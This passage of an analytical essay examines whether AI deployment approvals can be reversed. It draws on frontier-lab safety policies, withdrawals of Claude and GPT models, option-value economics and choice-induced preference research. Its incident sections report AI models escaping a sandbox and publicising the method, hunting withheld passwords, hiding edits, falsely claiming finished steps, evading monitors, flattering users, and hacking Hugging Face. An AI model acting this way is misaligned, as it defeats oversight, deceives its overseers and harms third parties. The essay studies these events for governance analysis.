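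Many updates get less attention than a new model. OpenAI applies its framework to an update only if it could plausibly reach a danger level that existing safeguards don't cover. Anthropic must publish a fresh risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A change that makes a model more charming but no more capable could be released without triggering either rule.

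### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment under certain conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

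Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

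Anthropic still makes two narrower commitments to delay, both for models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that seem to be doubling the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has not yet matched its competitors' safety and has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. In the more likely situation, where competitors are close and their safety is doubtful, it has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

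This change matters for persuasion because a company that commits to a pause does so before the model exists, so the model can't talk anyone into or out of it. Without the commitment, people have to make the decision about pausing when the model is finished, impressive and already in use around them.

Anthropic could always have been persuaded to drop the old commitment, though. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to the policy, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But changing the policy takes the agreement of more people than releasing a model does, so the commitment gave some protection even if a determined company could remove it.

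### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the new policy. With previous models, staff could use a version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. This model had improved so much that Anthropic worried about what it might do inside the company's own systems. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company therefore held a model back from general internal use for the first time, for a 24-hour review.

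During that day, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick sets of tests. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, pressed the model to steal its own weights, and tested a version in which they had suppressed its awareness of being tested. The model refused to steal its weights. The specialists found no sign of a consistent hidden aim and recommended going ahead, and the heads of research lifted the block. But the tests also showed that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not.

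The worst behaviour came later. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. One hid an unauthorised edit from the change history. When a researcher asked another to end a single evaluation, it also ended everyone else's similar evaluations.

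Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents among a very large number of otherwise uneventful sessions. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic admits it did not know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them internally.

More careful deciders would probably have made the same decision with the evidence available at the time. The behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests imitated badly. A small group of testers also gives a model a much narrower range of work than a whole company does. Anthropic notes that restricting access more tightly during a review limits what the review can discover. Some of the evidence needed to decide on internal use is available only after internal use has begun.

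An approval like that is unavoidably provisional, and it is safe only if monitoring continues. After this one, Anthropic monitored the sessions, adjusted the model's training several times and added technical measures against some of the leaks. It concluded that the risk had been manageable, that the final version was much improved, and that this kind of surprise set "a concerning precedent". It plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with more realistic tests.

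Anthropic next decided, on 7 April, who outside the company could use the model. It chose not to offer the model to the public, mainly because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and work out how to exploit them. Instead, it gave access to a limited number of partners who maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. Each partner then had to decide where to use the model, and Anthropic urged them to keep it away from settings where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

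### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Three days later, the US government sent a letter ordering Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

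In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tried the same with other models and found that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

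This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong incentive to describe the threat as small. If the account is accurate, the government interrupted a popular service over something that much weaker models could already do. Reopening an approval does not guarantee a better decision, but the episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from all of its users almost at once if the model runs on servers the developer controls.

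In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams urged developers to prepare a range of responses before releasing a model, drawing on how security teams handle cyberattacks. Developers could cut off particular users, limit how much anyone can use the model, switch off some features, forbid some uses or, at the extreme, shut the model down. A standing team would maintain these plans, and customers would know in advance that their access might change. The proposal covers only models whose developers still control access, so it doesn't apply to models with open weights.

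Anthropic was only partly prepared in June by the standard of that proposal. It could shut everything down but could not make the narrower cut the government had ordered. There was also no agreed standard for how serious a bypass of the safeguards has to be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

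The suspension also changed who takes part in later decisions. Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

### The rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had reversed a release of its own a year earlier, also after three days. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

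*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed OpenAI's review. It did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

The update was therefore flattering the same users whose approval counted in its favour. It didn't need to influence anyone at OpenAI directly. The flattery was an accident of training, caused partly by rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to get itself released. But this may be the closest thing on record to an AI system's influence over people helping to get it approved for release.

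That influence stopped working once the behaviour reached a much larger public, many of whom called it ridiculous or alarming within a weekend. OpenAI then promised to block future launches over this kind of problem, even when its metrics look good.

Releasing an update is among the easiest decisions to reverse because the previous version still exists, people were content with it a week earlier, and the developer can switch everyone back without asking them. In the cooling-off studies, by contrast, each buyer had to cancel individually, and few did.

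Developers normally retire a model because of its cost and because better models are available. Users sometimes object, and even this last decision about a model need not be final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

The longest interruption so far began before a release. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted them one at a time as it judged them safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant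 to deploy.

Astra, a model still in development, had played no part in the break-in. But on 7 August OpenAI told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company suspended all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also announced that government agencies and independent safety organisations would evaluate the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

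OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the critical level and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Part of its evidence came from tests that deliberately gave a model facing a very hard task the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took that chance in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

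The framework clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed an important product by several weeks and cited its own rules as the reason. But OpenAI was less prepared than the framework had led people to expect. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became critical. On 18 August, Astra was already suspected of being critical, and OpenAI had not yet made the update.

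Outsiders disagreed about the value of the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called it a legitimate effort and said that more researchers would have left the company without it. He also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In another Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge.

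OpenAI reports that it tested the safeguards that protected its public products in July and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Those safeguards were stronger than the ones in its own research environment. The company had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and missed some training and test runs in which models could use tools.

OpenAI has since changed its default so that, as under Harrison's rule for doorstep sales, work is no longer supposed to continue just because no one acts. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use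 it.

### Reviews after release

A company can also look at an approval again without waiting for something to go wrong. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests, including tests after deployment, among the things that such policies usually cover. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must cover every model in public use, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and review whether its decisions to begin certain internal deployments since the previous report still seem reasonable. Anthropic has also renamed the "Release decision process" part of its system cards because the risk assessment now informs more than a single release.

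As written, this is close to a renewable approval. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve both deployments and the report, and they can keep talking with the model between reports. The policy also sets no expiry date for a model's approval, so the model stays in use if the report is reassuring or if nobody acts on a worrying one.

The reporting requirement is narrower for internal models, which Anthropic has to include only if they pose certain risks well above those of the models in earlier reports. Any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy automatically meets that threshold. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model has raised the risk that much, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public could read about the incidents.

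Outside reviewers have an even smaller role. Anthropic must bring one in when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring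 was weaker than it looked.

The review is a good argument for letting outsiders see confidential material, since METR changed its mind about the monitoring after seeing some. It also shows how little an outside reviewer can do, because METR reported in October on conditions in July and has no power to withdraw a model. If METR's explanation for the low risk is correct, its finding will also stop holding as models improve, even if the safeguards don't get worse.

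The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law also prompts some regular review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must reconsider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

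These powers are clearest for models on the market. After the break-ins of 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but according to The Next Web, some lawyers think such testing is exempt from the law as research. The US order of 12 June did apply inside a company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it restricted who could use two models that were already on sale. It came three and a half months after staff had begun working with Mythos Preview.

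### What makes a company decide again

General release through a company's own servers is not a one-time decision. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update and Anthropic switched off Fable 5, each within days. The third premise of the single-yes argument is that reversal is impossible or comes too late. For this kind of release, that premise is usually false when harm builds up over weeks, as long as somebody notices the problem.

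Fading persuasion did not cause either reversal. On the two forgetting curves used earlier, 69 to 90% of a conversation's effect would remain after three days. New information reopened these decisions: complaints from the public, and a report from researchers at another company that reached the government. In the other two cases, OpenAI acted after a break-in and its own tests of Astra, and Anthropic acted after monitoring what Mythos Preview did at work. No company is known to have withdrawn a model simply because its leaders had become less enthusiastic.

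This is a problem for the idea that deciders are protected because persuasion fades. A director whose support has fallen below the level needed to approve a deployment changes nothing until someone raises the question again. In these four cases, the question did not come up again through a scheduled review. However, such reviews are new, and those that end in a decision to continue attract little attention. The public record also omits any model that should have been withdrawn but wasn't. The four cases show that companies can reverse a deployment, but not how often they would reverse a bad one.

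Companies seem to revisit decisions to withhold or delay a model more reliably than decisions to release one. Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, and nine weeks later it released a newer model of the same kind with stronger safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra on 7 August and declared it fit for release on 1 September. Both companies had used the time to improve their protections, so the later decisions may well have been good ones. But a company that has built an expensive model still wants to sell it, so it reconsiders a refusal without being asked. It has no similar incentive to reconsider a release unless a user, a rival, a regulator or a worried employee challenges the decision.

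Decisions to deploy a model internally get the least outside scrutiny. The public can't complain about a model it hasn't used, and regulators and outside evaluators mostly learn what the company tells them. Companies have begun to take this stage more seriously. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review in February, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Both companies wrote their own rules and rely largely on their own staff to notice that a model should never have been deployed internally.

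## Which approvals cannot be undone?

A company that regrets approving an AI system may want to withdraw the permission, stop the system from running, and repair the harm it has already done. Being able to do one of these doesn't mean the company can do the others. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 almost at once because it controlled the servers the model ran on. If someone had used the model a week earlier to steal a hospital's records, switching it off would not have undone the theft. A developer that has published a model's weights can forbid people to use it, but the copies they have downloaded will still work.

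The people who approve a deployment directly control only the permission. They may withdraw it once they are no longer persuaded, but this prevents harm only if someone can still stop the system or repair its effects.

The word "irreversible" tends to obscure these differences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. In practice, what matters is usually how much it would cost to restore what was lost. Permanence alone doesn't justify great caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but usually does little harm. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, separates effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody has to reverse. A chatbot stops giving bad advice when its server is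 shut down, but a flaw it wrote into a bank's software remains until a programmer finds and fixes it.

### Five kinds of approval

The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of approval.

| Approval | Can the decider take back the permission? | Can anyone stop the system? | Can anyone repair the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, quickly | Partly |
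| Release to selected partners | Yes | Yes, unless partners hold copies | Partly, with fewer users to trace |
| Publication of open weights | In name only | No | Partly, and mostly by other people |
| Access to sensitive systems | Yes | Usually, if someone notices in time | Often not |
| Use of a model to build its successor | Yes | Yes, but the successor remains | Only by checking or redoing the work |

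A developer can easily stop a release on its own servers only while the weights stay secret. If someone stole a copy, the developer could not switch that copy off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. In a partner release, the developer can cut off partners who use the model through the developer's servers, but it has to trust partners who hold copies to delete every one.

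An administrator can cancel an AI system's access to a company's records in a minute. This stops the system unless it has already made itself another way in or copied itself elsewhere. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make a leaked secret secret again. (Everyday requests, such as permission to read one file, raise the same questions on a smaller scale.)

The least familiar case is a model that helps to build its successor. Suppose a company lets a model write training code and grade the next model's answers, then discovers that the older model was untrustworthy. Switching off the older model leaves the successor unchanged. The company could trace everything the older model contributed, or return to an earlier version and train again, which might waste months of work. This review is harder if AI systems also did the earlier checks. According to *The 2026 Singapore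 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, and researchers still need ways to verify that AI supervisors are trustworthy.

The company can still stop the successor, because it holds all the copies. But the approval becomes harder to reverse with each generation. If the successor has helped build a third model, the company has reason to distrust both models and has more work to redo.

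### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to get. Determined users can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can't repair the copies either. A company can fix a flaw for every user at once when the model runs on its own servers, but each user of an open model has to choose to install the new version, and a criminal who finds the flaw useful will keep the old one.

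Users can also remove the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after the model was retrained on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most users don't need this skill, because one expert can publish a stripped version for everyone. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works about ten times as well against such retraining as defences added later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a developer has to filter the data before training the model, long before anyone votes on its release.

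A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, therefore recommend a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous when the weights will be public. If a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, they write, the response has to come from the wider world.

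Their framework leaves out the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. This seems too lenient, because even if publication made escape no more likely, the developer could no longer switch off the copies or see what they were doing.

A permanent release may still do little harm. Running the largest open models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so many people who could download one could not use it. A release also adds little risk if people can already download something just as capable. Many researchers therefore look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Both publications warn that small additions can accumulate over many releases. The most consequential release may be the first at a new level of ability, because other companies cannot take that ability out of circulation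 by withholding their own models.

Other people can sometimes repair the effects. Hospitals can stockpile vaccines against an engineered disease, and companies can rebuild their computers from offline backups after a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures would work against harms from AI. Repairs can also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

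### Why a good project might still wait

Economists began to study irreversible choices in this way in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher considered, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, whether to develop a natural area if development would destroy it for good and its value is not yet known. In their example, as Sunstein recounts it, the authorities can preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but they cannot preserve it once it has been logged. Preservation therefore has the extra benefit of letting them decide later with better information.

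Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average and then choose whatever looks best will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk and care only about the average result.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a company can publish now or in a year, and only the next two years matter. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publication brings benefits worth 10 a year. If the model is dangerous, publication does harm worth 25 a year. All these numbers are invented. The expected value of publishing now is

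0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

This is positive, so the company should publish if it has to choose between now and never. But suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The company could then wait, and publish only if the model is harmless. The expected value of waiting is

0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is better by 2. The company gives up the first year of publication, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3, but avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 25 = 5 in the second year. Economists call this gain a quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the increase in expected benefit from waiting, compared with the best choice available if the company had to commit now.

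Now suppose the company releases the model on its own servers instead, with the same benefits and harms. After a year it learns whether the model is dangerous, and if so it can withdraw it at a cost of c, for example in refunds and disrupted customers. The expected value of releasing now is then

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (25 + c) = 11 − 0.2c

| Cost of withdrawal | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
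|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 | Release now |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | Release now |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 20 | 7 | 8 | Wait |
| Withdrawal impossible | 6 | 8 | Wait |

The company should release now if withdrawal costs less than 15, and wait if it costs more. Between 15 and 25, the company would withdraw a dangerous model it had already released, but it would have done better to wait. Above 25, withdrawal costs more than another year of harm, so the company would leave the model running. If the company counts only its own costs and the harm falls on other people, it may leave a dangerous model running even when withdrawal costs little.

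### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein stresses that such losses often exist on both sides, and in the example, waiting forfeits the first year's benefits. If a dangerous model did harm worth 15 a year instead of 25, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 8, so the company should publish at once, even though it could never undo the decision.

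Waiting is also pointless if the company learns nothing from it. Suppose testing always clears a harmless model but catches only a share, s, of dangerous ones. The value of waiting falls to 3 + 5s, which exceeds 6 only if the tests catch more than 60% of dangerous models. Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which may make that rate hard to achieve.

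Some dangers may become visible only when people use a system. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that this generally favours faster adoption, because society finds the problems sooner. The journal Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that people can act on what they learn only if they can "un-deploy" the system or fix its problems later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a different model and finds that when society learns about the risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually.

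A developer can often learn from use without making the irreversible choice, by running the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Suppose the company does this for the first year, and that this brings benefits worth 6 if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, it does harm worth 10, because the company can monitor users and block some of the misuse. In the second year, the company publishes only if the model has proved harmless. The expected value is

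0.8 × (6 + 10) − 0.2 × 10 = 10.8

Running a pilot first is better than publishing now or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, likewise treats a pilot as a way to learn while keeping the larger decision open. But the company must still be free not to publish, because if it has promised to publish whatever the pilot shows, it can't use what it learns.

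Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners examined it first, and wider access followed. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

The original theory fits the publication of weights well because publication is all or nothing. Economists later disputed whether it also covers choices of degree, such as how many partners to admit. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does, and that the exceptions are unlikely to matter in practice. (Fisher was one of the two economists who wrote about the forest in 1974.)

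Getting the basic estimates right may matter more than adding an option value. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which the option value mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forest's other benefits. The same is true in the example with the weights. Raising the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 30% lowers the value of publishing now from 6 to −1, a change of 7, while the option value at 20% was only 2. An AI system that made its developers slightly too confident in its safety could therefore do a lot of damage.

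### How much protection is left

With the original numbers, publishing now is better than waiting if the decider thinks the model is more than 83.3% likely to be harmless. A conversation that raised the decider's estimate from 80% to 84% would therefore lead them to publish too early. If the estimate fell back to 80% a week later, the decider would wish the company had waited, but the weights would already be public.

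If the company had released the model on its own servers, and withdrawing it meant a loss of 5, releasing now would be the better choice for anyone who thought the chance was above 75%. The decider would rightly have approved without any persuasion. An AI system could still persuade someone whose honest estimate was 70%, but that person could withdraw the model later.

In the threshold model from earlier, this protection shrinks as reversal gets harder. The decider in that example started 10 points short of approving and gained 12.9 points from a conversation. If reversal takes 2 extra points of doubt, the influence fades enough for the decider to reverse the approval after between five days and two weeks, depending on which of the two forgetting curves is right. If reversal takes 6 extra points, this takes between six and eleven weeks. With 8 extra points, it takes at least three months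 and could take more than two years.

If reversal takes 10 extra points or more, the decider never withdraws the approval, even after the influence has gone completely. By then they are as opposed to approving the system as they were at the start, but not opposed enough to undo the approval. An influence that fades within weeks can therefore have a permanent result.

These times measure only how long a change of mind takes. Reversing the decision also requires that the system can still be stopped and its effects repaired, so the actual protection is weaker than these figures suggest. It is strongest for a release on the developer's servers whose harm builds up slowly. It is weaker when the company uses a model to build its successor, because each week of delay adds work the company would have to throw away. When an AI is given access to sensitive systems, the protection depends on how fast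 the AI could do damage, and may be close to nothing.

Published weights cannot be recalled, so the fading of persuasion can protect the decider only if it happens before the vote. A company that requires a waiting period for only one kind of approval should therefore require it for publishing weights. It should also be slower to publish weights than to release the same model on its own servers, even if the deciders are equally confident in both cases.

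### Harm before a release decision

Serious harm can also happen before anyone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then made it public. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a significant security incident during model evaluation.

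The intrusion happened during the tests that deciders are supposed to use to judge whether a model is safe to release. No model had persuaded anyone to approve anything, so the fading of persuasion could not have helped. Neither could a waiting period before release or a board that was hard to convince.

People at OpenAI had approved the tests and could stop them, but stopping a test doesn't undo an intrusion it has caused into another company's systems. This risk also complicates the advice to wait for more information. In the worked example, a year of testing did no harm, so the company lost only the first year's benefits by waiting. If tests can do damage outside the company, the calculation should include that expected harm too. An expected harm of more than 2 would make waiting worse than publishing now, and if even testing the model is too dangerous, the company may do best not to run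 it at all.

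## Does an approval outlast the persuasion that produced it?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but only if someone there wants to. In the threshold model, an approval can outlast the persuasion behind it if s, the extra doubt needed to reverse the approval, is large enough. Psychologists and economists have measured several effects that could lead people to keep an approval they would no longer give, but they haven't measured them in people who approve AI systems.

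### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported an experiment in which women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has just turned down a good toaster can ease that discomfort by deciding the toaster wasn't very good.

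A director might do the same with an approval. The AI's arguments may lose their influence, but by then the director may have found other reasons for having said yes, which may not fade at the same rate.

For half a century researchers repeated Brehm's experiment and kept getting his result. In 2010, *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, by Chen and Risen, pointed out that the design produces this result even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are noisy, and a choice reveals something about a person's taste that the first rating missed. Suppose everyone in a group gives a toaster and a kettle the same first rating, but half actually prefer the toaster by 2 points and half prefer the kettle by 2 points. Each person chooses the one they prefer. If the second ratings are accurate, the chosen item always comes out 2 points ahead, and the researcher records a change of mind that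 never happened. In Chen and Risen's own experiments, the gap appeared when people gave both ratings before choosing, so choosing could not have caused it.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof in Chen and Risen's criticism is incorrect, though the result holds in a particular case. They also noted that the gap appears when people choose blind, and a blind choice can't reveal a preference.

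Researchers have since redesigned the experiment to avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 of the corrected studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. The studies were small, averaging about 51 people each, but the effect is probably real, and it may last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated the holiday destinations they had chosen more highly three years later. This did not happen when a computer had told them what to choose.

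To add this to the threshold model, let J be the number of points that approving a system adds to the decider's support. The decider then withdraws only if

E × r(t) + J < g − s

When J is 3 and s is 2, the decider who started 10 points short withdraws the approval after about a month, instead of after five days to two weeks. When J is 8 or more, the decider never withdraws it.

Nobody knows what J would be for an approval. The experiments mostly offer people two things they like about equally. That matches an approval won by momentary persuasion fairly well, because a passing influence only changes the decisions of people who were already fairly close to saying yes. But someone who chooses between holiday destinations in an experiment doesn't get incident reports about the choice afterwards. A director who has approved a model will keep hearing how it behaves, and some of that may be hard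 to explain away.

### Writing the case for a release

A much larger test of cognitive dissonance supported the theory less well, though it did not use Brehm's design and so doesn't refute the findings about choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some were asked to write arguments for a policy they disliked, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded half of these writers that they were free to refuse and told the other half to begin. According to the theory, the writers who were reminded should change their opinion more, because they have no excuse for arguing against it.

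The original 1983 experiment had ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the replication, the effect of free choice was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), even though people reminded that they could refuse did feel freer to do so.

People who had freely argued for the disliked policy favoured it by 0.26 standard deviations more than people who had written about something else, and those who had been instructed to argue for it shifted by about as much. They may have persuaded themselves, which Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out. Vaidis and colleagues also found that the writers who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, which fits poorly with the explanation that people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort. In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers et al. (2024) concluded that there are substantial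 concerns about the reliability of this line of experiments.

The finding about writing may be the most useful one for a company, because an employee who has to draft the case for releasing a model may come to believe it more, whether or not they volunteered. But the students rated the policy immediately after writing, so this kind of persuasion might fade as fast as any other.

### Backing a failing project

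People sometimes put more into a project because it has gone badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on it. In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students handled a company's investments. Some chose which of two divisions to give research money, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. They then heard how the chosen division had done since and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the division about $13 million on average, while the average in each of the other groups was under $10 million.

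A chief executive who has approved a model and then reads a bad incident report could respond in the same way, by giving the model more engineers and a bigger safety budget. This might be the right response, which makes escalation hard to recognise at the time.

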